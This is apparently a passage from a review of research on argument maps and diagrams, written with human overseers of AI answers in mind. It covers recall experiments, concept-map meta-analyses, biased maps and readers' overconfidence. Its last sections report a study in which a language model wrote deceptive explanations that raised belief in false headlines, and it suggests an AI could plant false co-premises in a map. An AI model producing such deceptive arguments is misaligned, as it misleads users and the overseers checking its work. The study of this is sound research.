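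The comparison with summarising favoured the other two methods. The recall test, which Dwyer's thesis reproduces, had 12 questions, and the answers were the 12 sentences that the map and outline groups had copied into blanks, each next to the claim that would later prompt it. The summarisers had to choose what to write down. According to the 2013 article, the experimenters also told them to concentrate on the last paragraph of the text, which contains only two of the 12 answers in the version Dwyer prints. The thesis instead describes the instruction as a request to focus on the material the other groups were copying, so it isn't clear what the summarisers were told.

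The comparison between map and outline is much fairer, because both groups copied the same sentences in the same time. The map group scored 1.66 points higher, or 0.45 standard deviations. That difference is just significant in a plain t-test on the published averages (t is about 2.2), but it was not significant after Dwyer and colleagues adjusted for verbal and spatial reasoning ability, and probably for multiple comparisons. A larger experiment might well find a small advantage for maps.

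Dwyer and colleagues describe this experiment as testing the active "construction" of maps, but the students were doing a completion task. They had to decide where a sentence belonged, and the experimenters had settled everything else. No group spent the 25 minutes reading the finished map, so the experiment can't show that completing a map is better than reading one. In the second experiment, students who only read a 30-claim map for 15 minutes scored 10.83 out of 24, which looks better than the result for the students who spent 25 minutes completing one. But the topics and questions were different, so the scores don't show that reading is better either.

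### Why a map might be easier to remember

Dwyer and colleagues' main explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed. Working memory, which holds what people are currently thinking about, has room for only a few items. Some of the load on it comes from the material itself, since an argument with more interlocking claims is harder to hold in mind. The rest depends on how the material is presented, so a better presentation can reduce it. A map puts an objection next to the claim it attacks, while a prose reader may have to search for that claim, using capacity that could have gone into learning the argument.

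They also mention three other features of maps. A map arranges claims in a hierarchy, which helps people remember all sorts of material. It groups related claims by position and colour. It also presents the argument in both words and a spatial layout, which gives readers two ways to recall it.

Dwyer and colleagues predicted that a map's advantage over prose would be greater with 50 claims than with 30, because if maps work by reducing cognitive load, they should help most when the load is heaviest. The advantage wasn't reliably greater in either experiment that tested this. In 2010 the coloured map's lead was 1.51 points with 30 claims and 2.37 with 50, but in 2013 the map's lead was 3.07 with 30 and 1.21 with 50. Dwyer and colleagues suggest there may be a limit to how many claims anyone can take in within a few minutes, whatever the format. That's plausible, but if the lead could either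 grow or shrink as claims are added, it's hard to test the explanation by changing the size of the argument.

The other explanations have problems too. Colour had no reliable effect, though it is supposed to help with grouping. Memory for the argument did not last longer, as it should have if students had stored it in two forms. Students with better spatial reasoning remembered more only in the experiment on aggression, whereas those with better verbal reasoning remembered more in all four experiments. This is weak evidence that students mostly remembered sentences and that the picture played a small part.

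Dwyer and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to hierarchy, because students who worked with outlines did about as well as students who worked with maps. As in their training trial, this suggests that boxes, lines and colours aren't essential. But it can't separate the effect of hierarchy from that of lower memory load, because an outline also puts each objection directly under its target, so readers don't have to search for it. An experimenter could test this by rewriting the prose so that every objection immediately follows the claim it attacks, without any visible hierarchy. If readers of that version did as well as map readers, the benefit would come from keeping related claims together, which a careful writer can do in ordinary paragraphs.

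The prose in these experiments was not especially careful. Dwyer adapted Horn's map into smaller maps and matching texts. The 30-claim text about computers uses "however" repeatedly and refers to something "previously mentioned" that does not appear earlier. Dwyer accepts that the material may have been unclear but argues that this would have affected every group equally, since the claims were the same. That is true of badly worded claims, but a confusing transition between paragraphs affects only the readers who depend on the prose to work out how the claims fit together. Some of the map's advantage may therefore be due to the poor quality of the prose.

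The students, though, had read prose all their lives and had heard one lecture about maps. Dwyer and colleagues think more training might have brought out benefits for comprehension and for memory after a delay. In a later study in Iran, *Effectiveness of computer-assisted argument mapping for comprehension, recall, and retention*, Eftekhari and Sotoudehnama (2018) taught argument mapping to 120 undergraduates studying English as a foreign language, over 12 sessions. Half the students learned on computers and half with pen and paper. Everyone then had 15 minutes to read a small or large finished map, took tests of recall and comprehension, and took another memory test within two weeks. The computer group did better on all three tests. Neither the size of the map nor the students' level of English made a significant difference.

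This suggests that how people have learned to make maps affects what they get from reading one. Perhaps the students on computers simply got through more maps. But everyone in the study had training and nobody read prose, so the results can't show whether training closes the comprehension gap, as Dwyer and colleagues hoped. They also can't show whether 12 sessions of reading other people's maps would have prepared the students just as well as making their own.

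## Building a diagram or being given one

None of the Galway experiments compared people who built a diagram with people who read the same diagram ready-made. Other researchers have made that comparison, though mostly with diagrams that aren't argument maps. The most informative experiment tested students twice, first with their diagrams in front of them and then without, and a different group did best each time.

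### Predicting what a policy will do

Matthew Easterday, Vincent Aleven and Richard Scheines of Carnegie Mellon University published that experiment in 2007. They were planning a computer tutor to teach people how to weigh policies, such as responses to global warming. Before building it, they wanted to know whether diagrams help students predict what a policy will do, and whether students learn more by drawing the diagrams themselves.

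They used causal diagrams. In a causal diagram, each box holds something that can rise or fall, and an arrow means that one thing affects another. Suppose the town puts a toll on lorries crossing the old bridge. An article claims that the toll will cut lorry traffic on the bridge, that lorries widen the cracks, and that lorries avoiding the toll will drive past the school, where they endanger children. With a minus on an arrow wherever more of one thing means less of the other, the diagram looks like this:

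- Toll → (−) lorries on the bridge → (+) cracks
- Toll → (+) lorries past the school → (+) danger to children

To find the toll's effect on anything further along the diagram, the reader multiplies the signs on the way. Minus times plus is minus, so the toll slows the cracking, and plus times plus is plus, so the toll makes the road past the school more dangerous. Someone who has only the article must pick out the same claims, connect them and keep them all in mind.

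The 63 students went through four steps:

1. They took a pretest.
2. They trained on a policy text in one of three ways. One group had only the text, another had the text with a correct causal diagram of it, and another had the text with a software tool for drawing a causal diagram.
3. They answered questions about a new policy text, with the same kind of help as before.
4. They answered questions about another new text, and this time nobody had a diagram or a tool.

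In the third step, the students who had a correct diagram made more correct inferences about the policy than either other group. In the fourth, the students who had practised drawing diagrams made the most correct inferences, although they drew nothing during that test.

Both results make sense if answering a question takes two stages: working out the causal structure from the text, then reasoning from that structure to an answer. If a student gets the structure right with probability *s* and then reasons correctly with probability *r*, the chance of a correct answer is *s* × *r*, ignoring lucky guesses. With made-up values of 0.7 and 0.8, that comes to 0.56. A correct diagram gives the student the structure, which raises *s* to 1 and the chance of a correct answer to 0.8. With a drawing tool, the student still has to work out the structure from the text, and has to operate the software too.

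When the diagrams were taken away, all the students had to do the first stage unaided. Those with the drawing tool had practised it, while those with ready-made diagrams had been able to skip it. This is only a possible explanation, because the experiment didn't measure the two stages separately. It is consistent with the experiments Soderstrom and Bjork reviewed, in which conditions that made practice harder often produced more learning.

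Easterday's team concluded that a tutor should have students construct causal diagrams. *Policy World* describes the tutor Easterday went on to design, a game in which students investigate a policy question, build causal diagrams and interact with a Socratic tutor.

The experiment had only about 21 students per group, so it could reliably detect only large differences, and the differences found in small experiments tend to be overestimates. The result for ready-made diagrams has some independent support. In a doctoral thesis at Columbia University, David Mason ran four studies of how people reason about causal models, and he too found that people could reason better while using diagrams than while using text. They made more errors when words replaced the arrowheads.

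But in Mason's first study, people who saw diagrams did better on most tasks than everyone else only when the variables were abstract. When the variables stood for real things, people with diagrams did about as well as people with text. Readers of a diagram about tolls, lorries and schools can draw on what they already believe about those things, while a diagram of *A*, *B* and *C* gives them only the arrows to go on.

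A fuller account of the Carnegie Mellon work, published in 2009, supports the same conclusion. It adds a study in which experts and novices thought aloud while doing the same kind of task, so that the researchers could see where they went wrong. Background knowledge sometimes interfered with reading the diagram. In the bridge example, a reader who is sure that hauliers never change their routes might ignore the arrow from the toll to the school and so miss the effect on the children. People also used background knowledge properly, to supplement the diagram. The researchers concluded that a tutor would have to track students' initial beliefs and how the evidence changed them.

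Ignoring an arrow was a mistake in this experiment because the diagrams were correct, but an overseer can't assume that. If an arrow is wrong, the reader whose knowledge of hauliers interferes with following the diagram is the one who notices. Some of the habits that lowered scores here are therefore needed to detect errors. A high score on the immediate test shows that a student can follow a diagram, which is only part of reviewing one.

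### A diagram of one's own text

A diagram that one student builds usually differs in content from a finished one that another student reads. The builder includes the points she understood and thought important, while the finished diagram contains someone else's selection. If builders do better, it could be because they built the diagram or because people argue more fluently from their own ideas.

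Van Amelsvoort, Andriessen and Kanselaar (2007), in *Representational tools in computer-supported collaborative argumentation-based learning*, found a way round this problem. They studied Dutch secondary-school students aged 15 to 18, who argued in pairs about genetically modified food. The diagrams resembled argument maps, with arguments in boxes and arrows showing how they were related.

The work took six lessons of 50 minutes. Each student spent about 80 minutes reading sources and setting down an opinion, with arguments for and against it, as a text or a diagram. The researchers then paired students who had different views or arguments. Each pair spent about 150 minutes chatting by computer and writing a joint text. They could open the documents they had prepared, but not the original sources. Finally, the students spent half an hour revising their initial texts or diagrams.

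In one condition students drew diagrams, and in another they wrote texts. Both groups had their own work available during the discussion. Students in the third condition also wrote texts, but before the discussion the researchers turned each text into a diagram by putting its sentences into boxes, shortening them to fit, and using the linking words to decide on the arrows.

The students who received diagrams therefore had their own ideas, laid out by somebody else. If a diagram helps a discussion because of its layout, these students should have done better than those who had only their texts, but not if it helps because the student built it.

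The researchers used two measures of how fully each pair explored the subject. Breadth was the number of topics and subtopics the pair mentioned, such as health, hunger or the environment. Depth was a score that gave one point for an argument, two for an example or explanation, three for a supporting point or a rebuttal, and four for explaining how two arguments are related. In one exchange, Maria says the crops would give poor countries extra vitamins. Tom answers that those countries can't afford them and will lose their customers in the West. Maria says rich countries will help with money, and Tom replies that they already do. Those four turns earned 22 points.

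In her doctoral thesis, van Amelsvoort prints the scores of the 30 pairs in the main analysis, ten in each condition. They average out as follows:

| | Drew diagrams | Wrote texts | Wrote texts, received diagrams of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics in each student's preparation | 6.4 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Topics in the chat | 8.8 | 7.8 | 6.1 |
| Topics in the joint text | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Depth, chat and joint text together | 103 | 79 | 72 |

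The pairs who had drawn their diagrams covered significantly more topics than the pairs in the other conditions, and scored significantly higher on depth than the pairs who had received diagrams. The gap in depth between these two groups was about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for educational research. The difference in what students said was more modest, since the 31 extra points amount to about one and a half exchanges like Maria and Tom's in two and a half hours of work.

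Pairs who received a diagram did no better than pairs who had only their own texts, and they covered the fewest topics in the chat. Van Amelsvoort suggests that a diagram made by another person or a program may help learning only if students have to engage with it actively and can regard it as theirs.

The students who would later receive diagrams had prepared in exactly the same way as the students who kept their texts, but by chance in the allocation, their texts covered fewer topics (4.8 on average against 6.7). This imbalance probably didn't affect the discussions much, because pairs who had prepared more broadly or more deeply did not have broader or deeper discussions. Within the three conditions, the correlations between preparation and discussion in the printed scores are all between about zero and 0.13.

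The unequal start matters more for what individuals had learned by the end. Students who had received diagrams still covered fewer topics in their final texts than students who hadn't, but both groups had added about 0.9 topics since the start, so the gap existed before anyone saw a diagram. Students who had received diagrams also ended with fewer arguments (6.65 against 8.60), although the groups had started with about the same number.

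It is also unclear what drawing their own diagrams did for students. They had spent 80 minutes working with boxes and arrows before the discussion, while the students who received diagrams had spent that time writing prose. Drawing may have made the ideas clearer to them, or it may have taught them how such diagrams work. Larkin and Simon's warning that a diagram is of little use to someone who hasn't learned to make inferences from it would fit the second explanation. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have needed some students who learned to draw diagrams on another subject and then received diagrams of their texts on this one.

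The students who received diagrams seem hardly to have noticed that someone had made them. Only one remarked to a partner that somebody had made nice diagrams from their texts. These pairs opened the diagrams about as often as the other pairs opened their own documents, roughly 30 times per pair for about 20 seconds each time. Students generally, including those who had drawn their own diagrams, read the sentences in the boxes but paid little attention to the structure, and some called the diagrams texts.

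This may be why drawing helped only with simple contributions. The pairs who had drawn diagrams gave more examples and explanations (18.4 on average, against 11.6 with texts and 10.2 with received diagrams), but they didn't offer reliably more rebuttals or explain more often how arguments were related. Rebutting an argument is the closest thing in this experiment to finding a fault in one. Since the scoring rewarded quantity, a pair that gave many weak arguments could do as well as one that found a few good ones.

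Some pairs used their documents to find something to argue about, while others copied lines from them into the joint text. The first group had deeper chats, whatever the format, and van Amelsvoort considers these differences in approach at least as important as the differences between diagrams and texts.

An earlier experiment that van Amelsvoort ran with Munneke and Andriessen favoured the finished diagram. Pairs either built a diagram together during their discussion or inspected a finished one. The builders spent more of their effort organising the building. The pairs with a finished diagram discussed their opinions more and covered more topics, probably because the diagram made their disagreements easy to see. Building a diagram beforehand gave students something to bring to the discussion, but building one during the discussion took time away from it. An overseer with a deadline is more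 like the pairs who built during the discussion.

### When the ready-made diagram wins

Psychologists who study learning from textbooks have often compared building a diagram with receiving one, and their results frequently favour receiving one. They mostly use graphic organizers, which are spatial layouts, such as hierarchies or flow charts, that show how the ideas in a passage fit together. In *Three Experimental Comparisons of Learner-generated versus Author-provided Graphic Organizers*, Stull and Mayer (2006) predicted that students would do better with organizers made by the author. They reasoned that making an organizer ought to help learners understand, because they have to pick out the main ideas and connect them, but that it may also leave them too little attention for the content.

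In Stull and Mayer's first experiment, 156 students read a science passage. One group received organizers with the passage, one had to construct organizers while reading, and one read the passage alone. The three groups did about equally well on questions that asked them to apply what they had read. Stull and Mayer attributed this to the passage, which they thought was too demanding, and to the students' lack of practice with organizers.

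They then simplified the passage, gave students more training and replaced the blank page with templates. Among 116 students, those given the author's organizers scored 7.41 on average and those who completed templates scored 5.74, an effect size of 0.43. After they simplified the passage again and tested 98 students, the averages were 9.18 and 6.03, an effect size of 0.83. They warn against mistaking a learner's physical activity for learning.

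The warning is fair, but if, as they argue, completing a template hurts by overloading people, it should hurt less when the passage gets easier, and instead it hurt more. Perhaps the readers used the attention freed by an easier passage to think about the content, while the students with templates kept using theirs on the templates. That would save the explanation, but it would then be hard to say what result could have counted against it. The ready-made organizer also did better only when compared with templates, and not in the one experiment where students built organizers from scratch.

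Colliot and Jamet found that students who made a whole organizer remembered less and were worse at applying what they had learned than students given a ready-made one, but students who made only part of one did no worse. In a similar experiment with 81 undergraduates, a ready-made organizer improved both memory and transfer compared with no organizer, and filling in a blank one was no better than viewing the ready-made one. Filling in only some of the blanks may be a good compromise, since students who did so in *Increasing Text Comprehension and Graphic Note-Taking Using a Partial Graphic Organizer Task* got better examination results than students who studied complete organizers.

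The students at Carnegie Mellon who had drawn diagrams did best on the transfer test, but this need not contradict Stull and Mayer's results, because the two studies tested different kinds of transfer. Stull and Mayer's students had to apply what a passage had taught them to new questions about the same material. The Carnegie Mellon students had to reason about a new text, so they could carry over only a skill. A ready-made diagram can be better for understanding the passage it depicts and still be worse practice for reading the next one.

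An overseer's immediate task is to judge one argument with its map on the screen, which is much closer to understanding a passage. So the organizer experiments are mildly encouraging about finished maps, as long as the overseer can rely on the map.

### Pooled studies of concept maps

The largest body of evidence concerns concept maps, in which a labelled line joins two ideas, as in "ocean acidification – slows – growth of coral reefs". Noah Schroeder and colleagues pooled 142 comparisons, with 11,814 participants, between learning with concept maps and learning in some other way. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning with concept maps* (2023), a short review from the Technical University of Munich, reports their average effect sizes as 0.72 for building concept maps (75 comparisons) and 0.43 for studying finished ones (67 comparisons).

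The higher average for building doesn't by itself show that building works better, because the two averages are based on different comparison groups. Studies of building most often compared it with attending a lecture or discussion, which is easy to outperform, while studies of finished maps mostly compared them with studying a text, which is harder to outperform.

The gap between building and studying maps mostly disappears when both are measured against the same alternative. Compared with a lecture or discussion, building maps had an effect size of 1.05 and studying them 1.09. Compared with outlines, building had 0.40 and studying 0.72. These results give no evidence that building is better, and the figures for studying rest on too few comparisons (five and two) to show that studying is.

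By a rough calculation, leaving out comparisons with a lecture or discussion shrinks building's advantage over studying from 0.29 to about 0.1. Of the 75 comparisons that involved building, 32 were of this kind. Without them, and with every comparison counted equally, the average for building falls to (75 × 0.72 − 32 × 1.05) / 43, or about 0.47. The average for studying, which has only five such comparisons, falls to about 0.38. Schroeder's team gave some studies more weight than others, so the true figures would differ a little. They acknowledge that the comparison groups may partly explain why building came out ahead.

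Studying finished maps helped university students much less than schoolchildren. The effect size was 0.32 for university students, compared with 0.82 in grades 4 to 8 and 1.24 in secondary school. Schroeder's team suggest that a map spares younger readers the work of picking relationships out of prose, which university students can already do. This result bears on adults who read maps as part of their work, such as overseers, who are presumably practised readers too.

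The effects also varied with the length of the study. Building maps had an effect size of 0.40 in studies shorter than a week, 0.95 in studies of one to four weeks, and 0.72 in longer ones. The effect may have been smaller in the shortest studies because drawing a map distracts people from the content until they get used to it. In studies longer than four weeks, studying finished maps had an effect size of 0.70, almost the same as building them. That figure comes from only four studies, and Schroeder's team wonder whether it would hold up with more. Still, it is the nearest thing to evidence on the group that the mapping courses lacked, people who spend weeks reading maps and never build any. But these studies measured knowledge of a school subject, so they can't show that months of reading maps would improve anyone's critical thinking.

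Other syntheses mostly put building ahead, and most have the same weakness. Nesbit and Adesope, in *Learning With Concept and Knowledge Maps*, had earlier pooled 67 comparisons, all of which Schroeder's team reused, and found effect sizes of 0.82 for building maps and 0.37 for studying them. But the advantage of building over writing a text or an outline, which takes comparable effort, was only 0.19. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Concept mapping in STEM education*, pooled 37 studies from 2004 to 2023 and found an overall effect size of 0.63, with the largest gains when students built their maps independently.

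A meta-analysis of outlining reports memory and comprehension separately. Students who wrote an outline while reading remembered more than students who didn't, with an effect size of 0.59, and students whose text came with an outline had almost the same advantage, 0.61. For comprehension, the effect sizes were 0.59 for writing an outline and 0.34 for receiving one. So a finished outline may be as good as one's own for remembering a text but less good for understanding it. The comparison is only indirect, because the figures for writing and receiving an outline come from different sets of studies, with different texts and tests.

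Sometimes the test favours the builders. *Enhancing Students' Self-Efficacy in Creativity and Learning Performance* describes an experiment in which fifth and sixth graders either made mind maps or received them from the researchers. The children who made maps improved more, but the test measured how well they could summarise a text graphically, which they had been practising. The result supports having children make maps if the aim is for them to get better at making them.

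### Nobody received a wrong diagram

In every experiment described above, a reader who trusted the diagram without checking it would have done fine. The Carnegie Mellon diagrams were correct by design. The Dutch researchers drew theirs from the students' own sentences, and Stull and Mayer's organizers came with the passage. The pooled studies are about teaching, where whoever prepares a map normally wants it to be right.

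The formula from the causal-diagram experiment shows why a diagram's accuracy matters. A correct diagram raised *s*, the reader's chance of having the right structure, to 1. If the diagram's author is right only some of the time, a reader who trusts the diagram has the right structure with probability *a*, the author's accuracy. Trusting it is better than working alone only when *a* is greater than the reader's own *s*. A reader who gets the structure right 70% of the time would benefit on average from an author who is right 90% of the time, but would do worse with one who is right half the time. Readers can do better by checking the diagram against the text, but the experiments don't show how often they do, because the diagrams had no errors to find.

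An average can also hide the cases an overseer is there to catch. A reader who trusts the 90% diagram goes wrong on the other 10% every time. Someone who builds a diagram from the text will also make mistakes, but they may differ from those of the 90% diagram's author, so comparing the two diagrams could expose an error that neither person would find alone.

The other limit is that causal diagrams, organizers and concept maps record what a text says about the world. A correct causal diagram contains the answers to the questions in the Carnegie Mellon test. In the toll example, the arrows show the effect on the children. A line on an argument map represents a further claim, that one statement is a good reason to accept another. Even if the map is completely faithful to the text, a reader evaluating it has to decide whether that claim is true.

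The Dutch diagrams came closest to argument maps, but the researchers counted how much students said and didn't ask whether an argument was sound. To learn how building and reading affect error detection, someone would have to give readers a map with a misplaced line, or one missing a side's best objection, and see whether they noticed.

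## Maps that favour one side

An author who wants readers to reach a particular conclusion can mislead them with an argument map on which every claim is true. Suppose the resident who wants the old bridge closed to lorries gives the council this map:

- The town should close the old bridge to lorries.
  - Reason: The cracks in the bridge widened this year.
  - Reason: The bridge is in worse condition than it was last year.
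  - Reason: The latest survey found new damage to the bridge.
  - Reason: Lorries have another route.
  - Reason: Noise on the bridge keeps the neighbours awake.

A fair map of the dispute would show two reasons for closing the bridge and one objection with a rebuttal. The resident's map shows five reasons and no objection, the result of four changes.

The first three boxes are one reason, because the resident has worded a single survey's finding of wider cracks in three ways. A reader of the map could not confirm this by asking whether the second and third boxes could still be true if the cracks had not widened. They could, since a bridge can also have a rusted railing or a sinking pier. The reader has to look at the survey to see that all three boxes rest on one measurement.

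The resident's map leaves out the haulier's objection and its rebuttal, and nothing on it shows that they were removed. A reader might find it odd that nobody seems to disagree, or might rediscover the objection by wondering how long the other route takes. Otherwise the reader has to go back to the source, which helps only if it includes the haulier's letter. Checking the map against the resident's own letter would reveal nothing missing. The resident could also have kept a weak objection on the map to make it look balanced.

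The map also omits the claim that widening cracks mean the bridge is overloaded. This was the weakest part of the resident's case, because frost can widen cracks too. The omission is the easiest of the four changes to catch from the map alone, because under the Rabbit Rule something must connect cracks to lorries, and nothing does. But honest authors often leave out premises, so a gap like this is poor evidence of bad faith. A reader could find the claim the resident relied on in the source, but would need an engineer to judge whether it is true.

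The last box's link doesn't hold, because the neighbours were complaining about motorbikes. A careful reader could notice that no box connects the noise to lorries, but most people would assume the connection because lorries are noisy. Reading the neighbours' letter would correct this mistake. Some bad links are obvious without any source. If the resident had offered "The haulier sits on the council" as a reason for closing the bridge, anyone who thought about it would see that it isn't one.

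So a careful reader could find reason for suspicion in all four places, but the missing objection leaves the least evidence. Experiments can test how careful readers actually are.

### Reading the author's position from the drawing

A map can favour one side even when it includes every argument. In the first of two studies in *Show me your opinion* (van Amelsvoort and Maes, 2016), 20 first-year students at Tilburg University drew for-and-against diagrams on a whiteboard. Each student played the assistant to a director who wanted to persuade a board, either about making a university more international or about developing violent video games. The student received 12 cards, six with arguments for and six against, and had to use them all. The board already knew the arguments but not the student's position, which only the diagram could convey.

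The two sides therefore had equal numbers of arguments in every diagram, and only six students wrote their position out in words. The rest had to show it in other ways. All fourteen students who drew boxes around arguments boxed more of their own side's arguments than the other side's. All fifteen who used arrows pointed more of them towards their own side, and ten pointed them only towards their own side. Eight of the nine who chose a square or rectangular layout put their own arguments on the right, which someone reading from left to right reaches last. Nobody drew larger boxes around their own arguments, although seven did so around their standpoint.

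Checking these diagrams against the cards would reveal no omissions. But the students were unusually free to draw them as they liked. Mapping software that draws every box and line in the same style would leave an author less room for this kind of emphasis, though the author could still choose the order of the boxes.

In the second study, 94 other students looked at 17 of these diagrams and judged whether each author was for or against. They first saw each diagram on a screen for four seconds, and later studied it on paper for as long as they liked. Six groups saw different versions, in which the researchers had removed the colour, removed the boxes, lines and arrows, or scribbled over the words. Everything stayed in the same position on the page. The table gives the share of correct judgments, where guessing would give 50%.

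| What readers could see | Four seconds | No time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The original diagram | 68% | 79% |
| Words and graphics, no colour | 66% | 79% |
| Words and colour, no graphics | 63% | 68% |
| Graphics and colour, no readable words | 64% | 68% |
| Colour only | 62% | 64% |
| Graphics only | 55% | 58% |

After four seconds, students whose diagram had unreadable words did almost as well as students who had the original. The difference was not significant, so first impressions probably came mostly from colour and layout. With no time limit, readable words helped, and removing only the colour made no difference. But when the words were unreadable, students who had colour mentioned it in more than 80% of their explanations, and students without it did no better than chance. Van Amelsvoort and Maes also conclude that losing the graphics did more harm than losing the words, but both groups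 scored 68%, so the evidence for that is weak.

Even with the whole diagram and unlimited time, readers misjudged the author's position in about one diagram in five, although the author had tried to make it clear. Round diagrams caused some of the confusion, because some readers expected the author's own arguments to be nearest the centre, while others thought the argument started there and moved outwards to the author's side.

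These students had to say what the author thought, which is different from being persuaded. But an overseer who can tell which side a map favours at least has a reason to check what it leaves out. Newspapers sometimes print neutral overviews of a debate, with arguments for on the left and arguments against on the right. Van Amelsvoort and Maes suggest, but didn't test, that readers might wrongly infer from this order that the newspaper favours one side.

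### More boxes, more support

About a quarter of the explanations in the second study cited quantity. For example, a reader guessed that the author was in favour because there was more green than red. Four later experiments tested whether quantity also affects which side people choose for themselves.

In *How number and size of text boxes in argument diagrams affect opinions*, van Amelsvoort and Schilperoord (2018) showed people diagrams with empty boxes, and asked them to imagine that the boxes contained arguments and to choose for or against. People chose the side with more boxes, larger boxes, or both. They had little else to go on, so this experiment shows what people take the layout to mean, but not whether layout still affects their choice when they can read the arguments.

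The other three experiments put real standpoints and arguments in the boxes. The content of the arguments then mattered a lot, but the layout still had an effect. This effect came mainly from the number of arguments, while the results for size were mixed.

Judging a conclusion by the number of reasons for it is often reasonable, because five separate reasons usually support it better than two, but it goes wrong when the reasons aren't separate. The resident's three boxes about one survey would probably look to the council like three points in favour, though testing this would require giving some readers one reason in a single box and others the same reason split into three. An author can also inflate the count unintentionally, as happens in *Graphionale* when the AI system draws co-premises separately.

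### Feeling that one has understood

Readers who are confident they understand an argument have little reason to go back to the source, which is often the only way to find out what a map's author left out. It therefore matters whether diagrams make people overconfident, although psychologists have mostly studied this with science texts.

Serra and Dunlosky (2010), in *Metacomprehension judgements reflect the belief that diagrams improve learning from text*, had people study a text about how lightning forms and judge how well they had learned it. In the first experiment, people who had diagrams with the text rated their learning higher than people who had only the text, and they also scored higher on the test. In the second experiment, another group had decorative photographs with the text. This group rated its learning as highly as the diagram group did, although the photographs did not improve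 its scores. People seemed to judge their learning partly by the format, believing that pictures help.

So confidence rose without understanding only when the pictures were useless. It's hard to say whether a finished argument map is more like a useful picture or a useless one. Like a useful diagram, a map is about the content, but the Galway experiments left open whether maps improve understanding. If they don't, readers who expect them to will be overconfident. Nobody asked the Galway students how well they thought they had understood.

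In *On the Visualisation of Argumentation Graphs to Support Text Interpretation* (2023), more people liked argument graphs than liked plain text, and they reported a lower workload with the graphs on most scales, but results were otherwise about the same for the two formats. An overseer might easily mistake that sense of ease for understanding.

Later studies used two measures of how accurately people judge their own understanding. *Absolute accuracy* is how close a predicted score comes to the actual one. A reader who expects eight right answers and gets six is off by two. *Relative accuracy* is how well people can tell which texts they understood better than others. An overseer with 20 maps to review and time to check only five against their sources would need good relative accuracy to choose the right five.

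Neither the useful diagrams nor the photographs affected relative accuracy in Serra and Dunlosky's experiment. In a 2014 experiment by Allison Jaeger and Jennifer Wiley, relevant images also had no effect on relative accuracy, but decorative images reduced it. Wiley (2019), in *Picture This!*, found the same pattern for absolute accuracy. She also found that students' judgments depended most on how interesting they thought the material was.

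*Metacognitive Effects of Instructional Visuals* (Jaeger and Fiorella, 2024) reports the least encouraging results, from four experiments in which undergraduates read biology or chemistry texts. Students whose texts came with images were worse at judging which texts they had understood. In the first experiment, the images only repeated part of the text. An argument map also largely repeats its text, so this result may be the most relevant one for overseers.

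None of this work suggests that a diagram alone helps people judge their understanding better, though having to do something with the material sometimes does. According to Jaeger and Fiorella, the relevant images in the 2014 experiment improved accuracy when students had to explain the text to themselves as they read. Wiley, Griffin and George (2020) found in *Benefits from Sketching When Learning From Geoscience Texts* that prompting students to sketch while reading improved both their comprehension and their sense of how much they had understood.

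### When the author argues for a falsehood

The illustrations in these studies might have been useless, but none supported a false claim. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI system does argue for falsehoods, though it used prose explanations rather than maps.

In the main experiment, 589 people in the United States each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), received feedback from an AI system, and could then change the rating. Some people received only a label, such as "This is false", while others received a label with an explanation, which began "This is false because…". Everyone received a mixture of correct and wrong feedback. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations, which the researchers checked and filtered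 down to one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines.

In one of the paper's illustrations of such an explanation, a person asks an AI system whether vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The system names two processes that manufacturers really use and claims that they give off harmful gases, but there is no evidence that these processes contribute significantly to greenhouse emissions.

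Danry and colleagues analysed the ratings with a regression, and its coefficients imply these averages:

| Feedback from the AI system | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label with honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label with deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

People who received deceptive explanations ended up believing the false headlines slightly more than the true ones. Most of the damage came from the wrong label, which raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. The deceptive explanation moved each rating by another 0.25. (The paper reports larger coefficients for the explanations, 0.32 and −0.72, but these are interaction terms and can't be read as points on the scale.)

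The explanations made no reliable difference in a parallel experiment in which 610 people rated trivia statements. On average, they rated false statements 3.48 after a wrong label and 3.47 after a wrong label with an explanation. The labels alone may have persuaded people as much as was possible, since few people have strong views about trivia.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings of headlines 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones did. Many people presumably already doubted the false headlines and believed the true ones, so honest explanations had less room to change their minds. The larger effect therefore does not show that the deceptive explanations were better arguments.

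### Valid and invalid deceptions

The researchers also checked whether each explanation was a logically valid argument for the label. They broke the text into premises, inferences and conclusions, much as someone building an argument map would. An invalid explanation looks as if it supports the label but doesn't.

With false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations were less persuasive than valid ones (a coefficient of −0.35). People's average rating after an invalid explanation was about 2.35, roughly the same as after a wrong label alone. Validity made no significant difference for true headlines or for trivia. So people resisted bad logic when it supported a false headline, but the experiment found no evidence that they did so when it attacked a true one.

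Danry and colleagues suggest that some people noticed the missing connection, and that teaching logical analysis might therefore protect people from deceptive explanations. The experiment didn't test this, because nobody received any teaching. Participants who scored higher on a short test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people resist the first answer that comes to mind, were no better protected. People who trusted AI systems more were more easily swayed by wrong labels, but trust made no difference to how much the explanations added.

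People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic were somewhat more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues put this down to overconfidence. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI system's feedback, so the explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable. That would be similar to what Serra and Dunlosky found with photographs.

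Putting a deceptive explanation into a map could make an invalid step easier to spot, because a line would join two unrelated boxes. But a reader might also take the line as a sign that somebody has already checked the step, and the Dutch students who discussed genetically modified food mostly read the boxes and paid little attention to how they were connected.

A map is less likely to help when an argument is valid but has a false premise. The resident could repair the reason about noise by adding the co-premise "Lorries make most of the noise on the bridge". This would close the gap between noise and lorries and make the argument look better, although the new claim is false. A reader would need to know about the motorbikes to object. An AI system mapping the case for a wrong answer could add a false co-premise just as easily.

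## Argument maps of AI answers, some of them wrong

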